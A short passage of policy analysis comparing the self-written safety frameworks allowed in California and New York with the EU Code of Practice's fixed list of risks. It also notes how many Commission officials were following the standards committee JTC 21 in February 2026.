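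California and New York avoid writing a bad test into law by letting companies write their own frameworks, but they give up a common minimum level of safety. The Code of Practice is a compromise, because it fixes the list of risks and lets the methods change. That works only if officials can tell when a company's method is poor. In February 2026 the Commission had seven officials registered to follow JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises implementation of the whole AI Act.
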